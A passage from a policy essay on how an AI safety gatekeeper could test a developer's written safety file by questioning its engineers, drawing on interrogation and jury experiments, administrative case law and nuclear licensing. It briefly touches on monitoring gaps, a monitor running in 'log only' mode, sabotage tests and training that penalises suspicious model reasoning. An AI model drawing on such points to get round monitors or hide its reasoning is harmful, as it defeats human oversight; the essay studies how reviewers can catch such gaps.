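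People without this expertise then watched recordings of the interviews. They were right 79.1% of the time for the first expert's interviews and 93.6% for the agents'. The viewers could not ask questions, so their success probably came largely from what the experts' questions had revealed. It may also partly reflect the mix of participants, since a viewer who believed everyone would have scored well if most participants were honest. Still, the result is a reason for a gatekeeper to ask for a recording or transcript of a reviewer's interviews.

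The participants also knew whether they had cheated, and the experimenters could check. But an engineer may not know whether a monitoring program would catch a new kind of attack, however skilfully the reviewer asks.

Police interviewers sometimes hold back evidence, and *Police officers' use of evidence to elicit admissions* explains why. A guilty suspect who denies the offence without knowing what evidence the police have typically gives an account that conflicts with it. An innocent suspect is usually more forthcoming, and their account fits the evidence better. If the interviewer reveals the evidence first, a guilty suspect can make up a story that fits it.

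Hartwig, Granhag and Strömwall (2006) concluded in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* that interviewers trained in the strategic use of evidence become better at detecting deception. In *Guilty and innocent suspects' strategies during police interrogations* (2007), they studied how suspects respond by having 82 police trainees, only some of whom had learned the technique, question 82 mock suspects.

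A safety reviewer could use the same order of questions. Suppose the reviewer has found a week-long gap in the March monitoring logs. Before mentioning it, the reviewer asks an engineer to describe how monitoring ran that month. If the engineer volunteers the outage, that supports the rest of the account. If the engineer says monitoring ran without interruption, the reviewer knows this is wrong and can produce the log.

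The contradiction would not show that the engineer had lied. Unlike a mock suspect, who knows what he did an hour ago, the engineer may have forgotten the outage or never heard of it. The reviewer would still learn that staff can be wrong about monitoring, and so have reason to check their other statements about it.

The technique also requires the reviewer to have evidence without the interviewee knowing it. A reviewer who has only what the developer submitted has little to hold back, because the developer knows what it submitted. Access to raw records therefore makes interviews more useful. In 2025, METR did something similar without holding back evidence, by asking to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers.

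### Whether cross-examination exposes a flawed study

Much of a safety file consists of honestly reported technical results. The closest experiments on finding errors in such results concern expert witnesses in court. Researchers plant a flaw in a study and test whether people notice it.

Without help, people acting as jurors notice few flaws. McAuliff and Duckworth (2010), in *I Spy with My Little Eye*, gave participants one of four versions of a study: a sound one, one without a control group, one with a confound (a second factor that could explain the result) and one in which the experimenter's expectations might have influenced the result. Participants rated the sound study higher than the one without a control group, but not higher than the other two. Among participants given the study without a control group, those who thought it had been published gave the defendant higher guilt ratings.

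The same flaws could appear in an AI evaluation. Suppose a developer reports that novices who used its model completed only a few steps of a dangerous laboratory procedure. Without a comparison group that used only a search engine, a reader can't tell whether the model helped. If there was a comparison group but it had twice as long, the extra time would be a confound that could hide a real benefit from the model.

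Judges may miss such flaws too. *Making Science Clear in Court*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment in which researchers varied the quality of a psychologist's study in a similar way and asked judges whether they would admit it as evidence. The quality made no difference to their decisions. In a second experiment, judges were likely to admit testimony based on an intelligence test whether or not the test was reliable.

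Cross-examination is supposed to make up for this. *Expert Evidence*, a summary by the psychologist Margaret Kovera, cites her 1999 experiment with McAuliff and Hebert, in which cross-examination did not appear to make jurors more sensitive to flaws in a study's method. Later work by Austin and Kovera was more encouraging. A grant summary on Grantome describes cross-examination as a promising way to teach jurors about simple threats to a study's validity, but adds that questions remain.

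The type of flaw may explain part of the difference. Participants in McAuliff and Duckworth's experiment could spot a missing control group unaided, so a good question might be enough to show others why it matters. A subtler flaw may need more explanation than a cross-examiner can give through questions. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* notes that people without instruction did not realise that results from small samples are more likely to be wrong. If a cross-examiner gets a witness to admit that a test involved only eight people, people without that instruction may not see why it matters.

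Kovera's summary reports that opposing experts do identify flaws, but that their testimony seems to make jurors more sceptical of expert evidence in general instead of better at telling good studies from bad.

| Effect of the challenge | Rating of a sound study | Rating of a flawed study |
|---|---|---|
| No challenge | 7 | 7 |
| Listeners become more discerning | 7 | 4 |
| Listeners become more sceptical | 5 | 5 |

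A gatekeeper who merely became more sceptical would refuse more safe models as well as more dangerous ones. An experiment that includes only a flawed study cannot distinguish greater scepticism from better detection of errors, because either would lower that study's rating.

In *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors’ Evaluations*, Thompson and Scurich (2019) gave jurors at a county courthouse a hypothetical case in which a forensic dentist was the key prosecution witness. Jurors found the dentist less credible after a cross-examiner asked about the subjectivity of his interpretations and his exposure to irrelevant information that might have biased him. These are relevant weaknesses, but the lower rating does not show that jurors could tell a biased dentist from a careful one.

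Expert reviewers are better prepared than jurors. A specialist in evaluations already understands control groups and can spot many flaws by reading, as DeepMind's reviewers did. For such a reviewer, questioning probably helps mainly by supplying facts missing from the written record, such as how long each group had. The experiments on jurors are more relevant to a company board or a minister who has to choose between two specialists.

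### Opposing parties and neutral investigators

Experiments have also compared adversarial systems, in which opposing parties gather the evidence, with inquiries that the judge leads.

In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) asked 104 first-year law students to act as attorneys in a stabbing case. Half had to help one side win and could earn money from a favourable verdict. The others had to help the judge reach a fair decision. All could buy facts about the case, at a rising price, and then choose which ones to pass on.

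When only a quarter of the facts favoured the attorney's side, partisan attorneys bought about 26 facts on average and neutral attorneys about 20. When half or three-quarters were favourable, the two groups did not differ significantly. So partisans searched harder only when the evidence was against them. This partly supports Dewatripont and Tirole's argument that advocates have a stronger reason to keep looking.

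The partisans then passed on almost nothing that hurt their side. The researchers scored this bias on a scale where 0 meant an attorney passed on the same mix of facts he had found, and values near 1 meant he left out nearly everything unfavourable. Neutral attorneys scored between 0.01 and 0.15, and partisans between 0.81 and 0.97. Partisans were slightly less selective when they expected a partisan opponent, averaging about 0.85, compared with 0.95 otherwise.

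When a gatekeeper hires a critic to attack a strong safety case, the evidence favors the other side, and the critic may leave out tests that the model passed. The developer or a neutral reviewer therefore needs to report those tests.

Whether a judge-led inquiry or an adversarial one works better can depend on whether the opposing party has a clue to what is being hidden. In an experiment by Block and colleagues (2000), the party that deserved to lose knew a discrediting fact. When the other party had no hint of it, a judge who led the inquiry uncovered the fact more often and decided more accurately. The adversarial system did better when the other party had a clue to what the fact was.

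Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, used data from this research to study cases in which the decisive fact stayed hidden. Judge-led decisions were more accurate in those cases, contrary to Shin's model. People who decided after an adversarial contest were also more inclined to split the disputed amount equally. A gatekeeper might similarly approve an AI model with mild restrictions that neither side's evidence supports.

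These results suggest that an outside critic should receive leads, such as incident summaries or a list of tests, before questioning a developer. Without such leads, a gatekeeper may learn more by asking its own questions.

Competing experts can also help people who cannot tell which of them to trust. In *Nothing But the Truth*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) gave subjects 60 seconds to answer each of a series of two-choice mathematics problems. Subjects gained 50 cents for a right answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one. Two other subjects, acting as experts, saw the correct answer first, and each recommended an answer to the listeners. One expert benefited if the listeners were right, and the other had interests that conflicted with theirs. The listeners did not know which was which.

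The listeners answered better than people without any advice, although in theory they should have ignored both experts. This was mainly because the experts sometimes told the truth at the same time, and listeners trusted them when they agreed. A penalty for lying or a threat of verification often improved the results further. Within the range tested, small penalties could work as well as large ones, which is more encouraging than the earlier calculation about fines. But the stakes were tiny compared with the value of launching an AI model on time.

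Listeners also did better when the experts exchanged reasons, even though the experts in that version always disagreed and were no more honest than before. Unlike a bare answer, a reason gives the listener something to test. This supports asking an engineer how the company reached a conclusion, as well as whether it stands by it.

The listeners' knowledge of some mathematics may matter. In *Competition in the Courtroom*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) found that competing testimony alone did not enable unsophisticated subjects to perform as well as sophisticated ones. A gatekeeper without technical staff could have the same trouble following an argument about a model's training.

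### One appeal, decided on paper and after a hearing

In the UK, people appealing a disability benefits decision can ask a tribunal to decide from the papers alone or after an oral hearing. Tribunals allowed 46% of the Disability Living Allowance appeals decided after a hearing and 18% of those decided on the papers. People with stronger cases may be more likely to ask for a hearing, so this difference does not show that hearings help.

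Thomas and Genn (2013), in *Understanding tribunal decision-making*, removed this selection effect by giving the same appeal to 66 three-member tribunal panels. They chose a finely balanced case that had divided the original panel. The government had rejected a mother's claim for the allowance for her ten-year-old son, who had ADHD.

Some panels read only the original papers. Others read the same papers and watched a filmed reconstruction of the hearing. A third group read papers to which the researchers had added the information that came out at the hearing, such as details of the boy's medication, his violence at home and his activity at night.

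| What the panel received | Appeal allowed | Members completely or very confident | Chose to adjourn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original papers | 24% | 22–31% | 88% |
| Original papers and film of the hearing | 60% | 44–52% | 44% |
| Papers with the hearing's information added | 50% | 23–24% | 86% |

The range for confidence covers the two parts of the benefit, care and mobility. Members could instead adjourn if they wanted more evidence before deciding.

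The extra information appears to explain most of the hearing's effect. Adding it to the papers raised the share of panels that allowed the appeal by 26 percentage points, and watching the hearing on film raised it by another 10. But 36 panels saw the film and only 30 were divided between the two written versions, so the 10-point gap could easily be chance, and even the 26-point gap might be.

Thomas and Genn conclude that paper decisions could come close to oral ones if claimants supplied the same information in writing. But in this case that information came out only at a hearing, not through the government's claim form. They also recommend keeping oral hearings, partly because some claimants cannot express themselves well in writing. AI companies rarely have that problem, but their staff, like claimants, may omit a fact because they do not know it matters.

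In a safety review, a reviewer who already knows what to ask may therefore get most of the benefit of oral questioning from written questions. METR resolved several points this way, for example by asking for the score on a sabotage test. A conversation has a clearer advantage when the reviewer does not yet know which facts are missing.

The effect on adjournments is harder to interpret. The papers contained no official medical evidence, and almost all the members who wanted to adjourn said they needed it. The film did not supply that evidence, but it halved the share of members who chose to adjourn. The mother's account may have been enough to settle their doubts, or seeing her may have made them too willing to decide without the medical evidence.

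The results also do not show which decisions were correct, because nobody knew the right answer to the appeal. A rise in the share allowed could mean fewer mistakes or more. The panels that saw the film also could not ask questions, so the experiment measures the effect of watching someone else's questioning, which might be smaller than the effect of asking about one's own doubts.

Simply expecting a hearing made members less inclined to reject the appeal. On first reading the papers, 51% of those who expected a hearing leaned towards rejection, compared with 63% of those who had the same papers and expected no hearing. A reviewer who expects to question the developer may likewise leave some doubts open instead of settling them from the written record alone.

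### How questioning can mislead

Seeing a person can raise confidence more than it improves the evidence. In Thomas and Genn's experiment, members who saw the film were about twice as likely to be very confident as those who read the same information, and they found the mother more believable. She may well have deserved the extra trust, but a fluent engineer could make a weak claim more believable in the same way.

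Questioners can also be too sure of their judgement. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) tested how well people could tell true confessions from false ones. Police investigators were more confident than the other participants and more likely to judge a confessor guilty. The researchers then told a new group that half the confessions were false. This removed the investigators' bias towards guilt but made them neither more accurate nor less confident.

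Questioners can also give away the answers they are looking for. Alceste, Jones and Kassin (2020) found that interviewers let slip details of a crime to the person they were questioning, even with no incentive to get a confession. An innocent person who repeats those details can seem to know what only the culprit would know. People who saw how the details had leaked may have been less inclined to judge an innocent suspect guilty, and the researchers recommend recording interrogations in full.

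A safety reviewer might ask, "The monitor covered all the coding agents by then, didn't it?" An engineer who isn't sure may agree, and the reviewer's notes then record what looks like independent confirmation. Asking instead "Which agents did the monitor cover in March?" leaves the engineer to supply the facts. A full record of the questions and answers lets a gatekeeper see which kind of question produced an answer.

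Adversarial questioning can mislead in other ways. Haw (2012), in *Adversarial Economics in Antitrust Litigation*, argues that a contest between experts can make small disagreements look important and hide what most specialists agree on. In the economic model in Fluet and Lanzi's *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, cross-examination without safeguards makes decisions worse because the questioner tries to persuade the court that the other side is withholding something. Letting the witness's own side ask further questions corrects this in the model. A developer should likewise be able to explain an answer that a critic has made look evasive.

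### What nobody tested in these experiments

None of these experiments had expert reviewers question engineers about a technical file. In the interrogation studies, the people being questioned knew the truth about one simple act. The jury studies used listeners with little scientific training, and the tribunal panels judged a family's daily life. An engineer, by contrast, may know only part of a system, and the reviewer may know more about how such systems fail.

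Researchers could adapt Thomas and Genn's design to test this. They could plant known errors in a safety file and brief several engineers on the system behind it. One group of reviewers would read only the file, a second would also send written questions, and a third would interview the engineers. A fourth group would read transcripts of those interviews. Comparing the last two groups would help show whether any benefit of interviews comes from asking the questions or from knowing the answers.

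The researchers would need to count false alarms as well as errors found, since reviewers who object to everything would find every planted error. They would also need to give each group the same time, because an interviewer might do better by spending longer on the file.

The planted errors should include some that a reader could find in the file, some that only an engineer knows about, and some that nobody at the company has noticed. Interviews should help most with the second kind, but a good question might also lead an engineer to notice a missing test.

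## When does the law accept a decision on written evidence?

American and British law let officials decide many important matters from documents alone, but require a hearing for some disputes. Courts are more likely to require oral evidence when a dispute is about credibility than when it is about technical judgement. A dispute about credibility concerns whether a particular person is telling the truth or remembers an event correctly. In a dispute about technical judgement, both sides may accept the same data but disagree about what it means.

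### Welfare payments and disability payments

In 1968 New York City could stop a family's welfare payments after a caseworker, a supervisor and a more senior official considered the case. The recipient could send the senior official a written statement, but could not speak to that official or question anyone until the payments had stopped. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that this violated the constitutional right to due process, meaning fair procedure.

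Many recipients lacked the education to write effectively. They also could not adapt a written statement to the points that seemed to matter to the official. The caseworker could present the recipient's side, but had usually gathered the evidence against the recipient. The Court called written submissions "a wholly unsatisfactory basis for decision" where truthfulness was at issue. It required an informal hearing at which recipients could speak and cross-examine the witnesses against them. In a footnote, it left open whether written submissions would be enough if nobody disputed the facts.

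AI developers can write well enough, but the other two objections still apply to a safety file. A reviewer who has doubts cannot question a document. A developer that summarises an outside tester's criticisms in its own system card is also in much the same position as the caseworker, so a gatekeeper should ask for the tester's original report.

Six years later, the Court accepted a mainly written procedure in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reproduces. Eldridge had received disability benefits for anxiety and back strain. A state agency obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, told him it thought his disability had ended, and invited him to send more information. He disputed the finding in writing. The payments stopped without a hearing, although he could have had one later.

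The Court weighed three factors:

1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of additional or different safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

On the first factor, the Court noted that disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need. A mistake was therefore less likely to leave someone destitute, although a final decision after a hearing could take more than a year.

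The second factor also favoured the written procedure. Most decisions depended on reports by doctors, who could communicate well in writing and often had X-rays or laboratory results to support their conclusions. Recipients could also read the whole file and the agency's provisional reasons before replying. On the third factor, the Court expected hearings to be expensive, partly because payments would continue until each hearing ended.

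The two sides disagreed about how often the existing procedure went wrong. Officials had reversed 58.6% of one group of appealed decisions, but only 3.3% of decisions overall. The Court gave these figures limited weight because a reversal did not necessarily mean that the first official had misjudged the original file. People could submit new evidence on appeal, and 30% to 40% of appealed cases involved a new medical examination.

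The Court also designed its rule for typical cases, so it did not require a hearing in every disability decision, even though it accepted that credibility would matter in some. This makes sense for a programme that was paying about 3.7 million people. But a gatekeeper that reviews a dozen AI models a year can choose a procedure for each disputed claim, and one mistake could affect many more people than a mistake in one disability decision.

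### When an expert's written report is enough

Pedro Perales, a truck driver in Texas, claimed disability benefits after hurting his back at work in 1965. His own doctor, who had seen him more than 30 times, testified that he was permanently disabled. Other doctors who had examined Perales sent unfavourable reports but did not testify. One surgeon wrote that Perales was obviously trying to exaggerate his difficulties.

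A lower court held that these reports could not defeat the claim when live witnesses contradicted them. Justice Blackmun (1971), in *Richardson v. Perales*, wrote for the majority that they could. His reasons included these:

- The doctors had examined Perales themselves and had no stake in the outcome.
- They had used accepted tests and described their findings in detail.
- Five specialists had reached consistent conclusions independently.
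- Perales could have asked for an order requiring the doctors to attend for cross-examination, but had not done so.

Cost mattered too, because the system held more than 20,000 disability hearings a year. Blackmun added that the doctors disagreed about medicine but that nobody had attacked their honesty. However, the surgeon had questioned Perales's honesty, so the case was not purely technical. Justice Douglas, dissenting with two colleagues, thought cross-examining the doctors was essential in such injury cases.

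Later courts limited the use of written reports. According to Mass Legal Services' *Browne V. Richardson*, a report by a doctor who had neither examined the claimant nor testified could not by itself support a refusal. The court called it "hearsay based on hearsay". In *Josephine Gullo v. Joseph Califano, Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare*, the court found that the claimant was denied due process because the judge had relied heavily on a doctor's report that she had no chance to rebut.

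For an AI model, the closest equivalent to the reports in Perales's case would be an outside laboratory's report on tests it ran itself. That report would be stronger evidence if the laboratory used established methods and let the gatekeeper question its staff. A consultant who only read the developer's results is more like the doctor in *Browne*. They can find bad reasoning, as DeepMind's reviewers did, but add little evidence that the developer ran the tests as described.

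The developer's own evaluation report lacks the independence that Blackmun relied on, because the company wants to release the model. Agreement between several reports is also weaker evidence if they repeat one test, as most of DeepMind's awareness tests did.

### Licence applications

American federal agencies also have a general rule for formal hearings, 5 U.S.C. 556(d) (*Hearings; presiding employees; powers and duties; burden of proof; evidence*). It gives each party the right to cross-examine as far as "a full and true disclosure of the facts" requires. But for initial licence applications, claims for money or benefits, and rule-making, an agency can take all or part of the evidence in writing if this does not prejudice any party.

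The Attorney General's 1947 manual on the law explains the exception in its chapter *Section 7--Hearings*. Licensing often involves large amounts of technical and statistical data, which an applicant can submit as exhibits instead of having witnesses read it aloud. The truthfulness and manner of witnesses are typically unimportant in these cases. According to the manual, it is hard to see how written evidence would prejudice a party that had enough opportunity to rebut it. The manual also quotes Congress's view that parties should still be able to cross-examine witnesses where this is necessary to bring out the truth.

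Permission to release a new AI model would resemble an initial licence, so a gatekeeper could take benchmark results in writing and question staff only about particular points the documents left unresolved. The exception covers only initial licences, so a developer facing later withdrawal of its permission would have a stronger claim to present its case orally.

The rule applies only where another law requires a formal hearing, so it would not automatically govern an AI review. Its prejudice test protects only the parties to the proceeding, who may not include the people the model might harm.

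### Energy regulation and the need for more than an allegation

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity and interstate gas pipelines in the United States, decides many disputes through a "paper hearing". The parties submit written material and the commission decides without witnesses or lawyers appearing in person, according to *Report of the Committee on Administrative Practice*. ACUS, a federal body that studies how agencies make decisions, reported that the full commission had presided over only one evidentiary hearing in seven or eight years. The commission can also send cases to administrative judges for hearings.

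A party that wants a hearing before the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must first show that one would be useful. According to the Tenth Circuit (2000), a federal appeals court, the party must allege facts that matter to the decision, offer adequate evidence for them, and show that they are in dispute. Even then, FERC may decide that written evidence is enough.

In *Blumenthal v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, Judge Kavanaugh (2010) quoted the rule that the Commission can resolve factual issues on a written record unless motive, intent or credibility is at issue, or the parties dispute a past event. The case concerned the pay of executives at ISO New England, a non-profit company that runs the region's electricity market. Its president was to receive $984,000 in 2009. The company had hired Mercer, a consulting firm, which reported that the pay was reasonable.

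One of Connecticut's two objections to the report was that Mercer was biased because it wanted to be hired again. Kavanaugh found no evidence of this beyond Connecticut's assertion, and the assertion alone was not enough to require a hearing. FERC had pointed out that any paid consultant, including one hired by Connecticut, would have the same motive.

The other objection was that Mercer had compared ISO New England, with annual revenue of about $128 million, to companies with revenue in the billions. Mercer had replied that the jobs were similarly complex and that ISO New England competed with larger employers for staff. FERC had a detailed written explanation of Mercer's choice of companies, and the court accepted that FERC could resolve the dispute without a hearing.

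The court's role was to decide whether FERC had acted reasonably, not whether Mercer had chosen the right companies, so the ruling does not show that a hearing would have added nothing. Connecticut's written objections had already been useful. ISO New England initially disclosed only the total for all its executives, but it supplied individual figures and Mercer's report after Connecticut objected.

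Requiring evidence before a hearing spares agencies expensive hearings held only to search for evidence. But in an AI review, evidence of a problem may emerge only when someone asks questions. When METR requested more detail on Anthropic's checklist answer about training, it had no proof that the answer was wrong. A gatekeeper could therefore send written follow-up questions on doubt alone, and reserve cross-examination for disputes where it has some evidence of a problem.

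A speaker's manner is a poor guide to honesty, so the better reason to question a witness about a past event is to learn facts missing from the file.

Some disputes would remain even if both sides agreed on every fact. The rule that Kavanaugh quoted comes from a case in which a pipeline's customers complained that FERC had shifted financial risk onto them by changing how the pipeline charged them. In *Union Pacific Fuels Inc v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, Judge Edwards (1997) wrote that even if all their factual claims were correct, FERC's decision would not be arbitrary, because FERC had a reasoned policy of promoting competition. Cross-examining the pipeline's managers could not have shown whether competition was worth the added risk to these customers. The invented safety file's claim that the remaining risk is acceptable raises a similar problem.

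An oral hearing also does not always include questioning. *Peoples Counsel v. DC PSC* (2026) describes a "legislative-style hearing" that a commission in Washington, D.C., held before approving a $123.4 million increase in electricity rates. The parties could argue their case aloud but could not present or cross-examine witnesses. An AI developer's presentation to a company board could have the same weakness.

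### British parole and planning decisions

The UK Supreme Court was more willing to require oral hearings in *Osborn v Parole Board* (2013). The Parole Board had refused three prisoners an oral hearing after considering their cases on paper. The court ruled that the board must hold one whenever fairness requires it, given the facts and what is at stake. This includes cases where important facts are in dispute, where the board needs to hear an explanation in person to judge whether it is credible, and where it cannot otherwise properly assess the risk a prisoner poses.

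The court in *Osborn* also told the board not to refuse hearings merely to save time and money, and to favour a hearing in cases of doubt. *Mathews*, by contrast, counts cost as a reason not to hold one. The *Osborn* court also reasoned that people should be able to take part in decisions with important consequences for them, even if doing so does not change the result. That reason is weaker for a company seeking to release a product.

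Parole decisions, like AI safety reviews, require a forecast of danger to the public. A prisoner's good behaviour in custody may not predict his behaviour after release, just as a model's good behaviour in tests may not predict its behaviour in use. Questioning a prisoner can reveal his plans and attitudes, but a model's answers about its own intentions are much harder to interpret, so the useful witnesses in an AI review are the people who built and monitored the model.

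The Planning Inspectorate, the government agency that handles planning appeals in England, chooses one of three procedures for each appeal based on what the inspector needs to find out.

| Procedure | When it is suitable |
|---|---|
| Written representations | The inspector can understand the issues from the documents and a site visit |
| Hearing | The inspector needs to ask questions or clarify points in a discussion |
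| Inquiry | The evidence needs formal questioning by an advocate, for example because it is complex or witnesses should give it on oath |

A planning inspector may need only documents and a site visit to decide objections to a house extension that blocks a neighbour's light. If two traffic experts have used different assumptions, the inspector may want to discuss those assumptions at a hearing. Because of the site visit, even the "written" procedure includes some independent checking, which is missing when a gatekeeper only reads an AI developer's file.

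Under the Planning Act 2008, which covers very large projects such as power stations, inspectors examine an application mainly through written representations. They must hold a hearing on an issue if they need one to examine it adequately or to give an interested party a fair chance to put its case. The inspectors normally ask the questions at these hearings. They let someone else question a witness only where this is necessary to test the evidence adequately or to be fair to a participant.

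A gatekeeper could copy this arrangement by questioning engineers itself and letting an outside critic take over on points the critic knows better. That would limit hostile questioning that adds nothing, but the gatekeeper would need enough technical knowledge to notice an incomplete answer.

### The peanut butter hearing

The standard American example of wasted cross-examination is a dispute over peanut butter. In 1959 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a standard for what manufacturers could sell under that name. The main question was whether the product had to contain at least 90% peanuts, as the FDA wanted, or 87%, as manufacturers preferred.

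The law then entitled objectors to a formal hearing with cross-examination. The FDA held one in 1965 and 1966, and the transcript ran to more than 7,000 pages. The FDA kept the 90% minimum, and an appeals court upheld it in 1970. The standard became enforceable more than a decade after the first proposal. Throughout, the manufacturers and the agency had to pay lawyers and experts, while companies that opposed the rule could keep selling products made to their existing recipes.

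A laboratory could measure the percentage of peanuts in a jar. The harder question was how much oil and sugar a product could contain before the name "peanut butter" misled shoppers. Witnesses could give opinions on that, but choosing between 87% and 90% peanuts did not require deciding which witnesses were telling the truth.

An AI gatekeeper could waste time in the same way by cross-examining experts on whether a benchmark threshold should be 40% or 43%. It could instead ask each side to explain in writing how the three percentage points would change the risk. But a few oral questions may help with technical evidence. For example, if the report is unclear about whether the testers excluded failed runs, an engineer might be able to answer in a minute. The peanut butter hearing supports limiting the subject and length of cross-examination more than it supports banning it from technical disputes.

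### Applying the three factors to a training claim

In the invented safety file, the developer states that it never trained the model on the content of the model's written reasoning. Suppose a former employee tells the gatekeeper that one experimental run did penalise suspicious reasoning, and the developer denies this in writing. The dispute is about a past event, and the employee's account is more than a bare allegation, so FERC's rule would favour going beyond the written record.

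The gatekeeper can use the *Mathews* factors to decide how much to investigate. The developer has an interest in releasing the model without delay. The existing procedure could easily produce a mistake, because the developer wrote both the original claim and the denial. The gatekeeper could reduce that risk by questioning the engineers who ran the experiment and checking the settings that the training system recorded. These steps would take staff time and delay the release.

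With invented figures, the comparison might look like this:

- After reading the file, the gatekeeper thinks there is a 20% chance that the claim is false.
- Questioning the engineers and checking the settings would expose a false claim 75% of the time.
- The extra work would cost the gatekeeper $100,000 and the developer $2 million in delay.

A gatekeeper that accepts the claim without the extra work has a 20% chance of being wrong. The extra work costs $2.1 million and cuts the chance of accepting a false claim to 5%, so it prevents this mistake in 15% of cases. It is worth doing if accepting a false claim would cause more than $14 million of harm on average. A 1% chance of a $1.4 billion incident would reach that figure.

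Most of that harm would fall on people other than the developer, but courts applying *Mathews* consider the risk of wrongly depriving a party of something. If the gatekeeper is about to refuse approval because of the former employee's account, the developer has a good argument for a hearing under that test, since on these figures there is an 80% chance that the developer's claim is true. If the gatekeeper is about to approve the model, the developer has no reason to ask for a hearing, which would delay the decision and might lead to a worse result.

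*Goldberg*, *Mathews*, *Perales* and *Osborn* all concern fairness to the person facing the decision. None of them gives the public a right to more questioning before an official decides in that person's favour. In *Mathews*, the public interest appears mainly as a reason to save money. A gatekeeper that uses the *Mathews* test for a safety review should count harm to outsiders from a wrongful approval as well as harm to the developer from a wrongful refusal.

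Planning and energy law let affected people take part in decisions. Residents can object to a power station, and Connecticut could challenge the ISO New England pay plan even though it was not the applicant. An AI gatekeeper could let an outsider object or appoint someone to represent the people at risk. The representative could press for more questioning when the developer and the gatekeeper were both satisfied with the documents, but would need access to the confidential file.

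The gatekeeper must also decide how to use the former employee's evidence. Under *Goldberg*, welfare recipients could confront the witnesses against them, and a developer might demand the same. Having to face a former employer's lawyers could discourage other employees from coming forward. If the training system's records confirm the account, the gatekeeper can rely on them and may not need to identify the employee. The AI law it operates under determines whether it can compel the developer to produce the records.

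## How do nuclear regulators combine documents with questioning?

A company that wants to build a nuclear power reactor in the United States needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). NRC staff read the company's safety analysis and question the company about it. A committee of experts gives a second opinion, and opponents can ask for a hearing. In 2026 the NRC shortened or weakened several of these checks, mainly to approve reactors faster.

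### From application to licence

In its safety analysis report, the company describes the reactor, the accidents that could happen and the systems that should prevent or contain them. NRC engineers compare the report with the agency's regulations. If they can't reach a conclusion from the text, they send the company a written request for additional information, and the answer becomes part of the formal record.

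The staff also audit calculations and other supporting files that the company did not submit. If they want to rely on something they find, the company normally has to submit it formally, so that the record contains the basis for the decision. In METR's reviews of Anthropic, by contrast, some of the answers that changed METR's assessment stayed in private correspondence.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of technical experts separate from the NRC's staff, also reviews applications. Its members can question both the company and the NRC engineers who assessed its work at public meetings. The NRC narrowed the committee's role in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

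Reviews can take a lot of work even for a familiar design. Two reactors planned at Turkey Point in Florida were the fifth project to use the AP1000 design, which the NRC had already certified. The review still took 89,000 staff hours, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A ‘fresh look’ at the mandatory hearing*. That is about 45 people working full time for a year.

### Formal and informal hearings

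People whose interests a licence could affect can ask for a hearing on specific objections, which the NRC calls contentions. A three-member board usually hears the case. One member has experience of running legal proceedings, and the other two have technical or other relevant qualifications.

Until 2004, the NRC ran reactor hearings much like trials. Judge Selya wrote in *Citizens Awareness Network, Inc. v. United States of America* (2004) that some lasted as long as seven years. New rules that year made informal hearings the normal procedure.

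| | Formal hearing | Informal hearing |
|---|---|---|
| How the parties get information | They can demand documents, send written questions and question witnesses before the hearing | Each party must disclose relevant documents and data, and its experts' reports |
| Who questions the witnesses | The parties' lawyers | Normally the judges |
| What an opponent can do | Cross-examine | Propose questions in advance, or ask permission to cross-examine |

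In an informal hearing, the judges do not have to ask the questions that the parties propose. A party that wants to cross-examine must submit a plan and show that cross-examination is necessary for an adequate record. The plan goes into the record even if the judges refuse the request, so a court could later see what the party wanted to ask.

Technically qualified judges are more likely than a lay jury to understand an answer, but they may miss things that an opponent would notice. Suppose an AI engineer mentions at a hearing that a monitoring program was running in "log only" mode. A critic who knows the software may realise at once that the program could not have stopped anything. Under the NRC's informal rules, the critic could not propose a new question at that point unless the judges invited one.

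The NRC kept formal hearings for some reactor disputes. The rule is 10 CFR 2.310(d), which appears in eCFR's *Selection of hearing procedures*, part of the government's online code of regulations. As of July 2026, it required a formal hearing if the judges found that they could not resolve a contention without deciding at least one of these:

- a factual dispute about a past activity, where an eyewitness's credibility is likely to be at issue;
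- the motive or intent of a party or eyewitness, where this matters to the result.

These are close to the exceptions that federal energy regulators recognise when they decide cases on paper. In the invented AI safety file, a former employee's claim that the developer had penalised suspicious reasoning in one training run would probably qualify as an exception, but a dispute over what a score of 12 out of 100 implies would not.

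Anthropic's wrong answer to METR about training pressure would probably not have qualified for a formal hearing under the NRC's rule either. It concerned a past activity, but nobody had reason to doubt an eyewitness's honesty. A judge in an informal hearing could still have uncovered the mistake by asking for details, as METR did. A gatekeeper could therefore use the rule to decide who should ask questions, but not whether questioning is needed.

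### The 2004 court challenge

Citizens Awareness Network and other public interest groups asked a federal appeals court to strike down the new rules, with support from the attorneys general of five states. The groups argued that without the old powers to demand information, they could not obtain technical details that the company and the NRC staff already had. They also said citizens' groups often could not afford experts and had to make their case by cross-examining the other side's experts. They added that cross-examination strengthened public confidence in the result.

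The NRC's administrative judges agreed that cross-examination helped in many licensing hearings. They thought witnesses were less likely to exaggerate if they knew they would have to defend their statements.

The NRC had already used informal procedures for licences to handle nuclear materials. It wrote in *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004) that an adequate record usually did not require trial-like procedures, which had too often led to long and expensive cases. It also argued that cross-examination did not always help resolve scientific or technical questions.

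The court upheld the rules. Selya reasoned that federal law entitles parties only to the cross-examination needed to bring out the facts fully, and the NRC had said it would apply the same standard. The company also has the burden of proof, which gives it a reason to provide enough information. The groups argued that the danger from reactors justified stronger safeguards, but the court could not require more than Congress had required.

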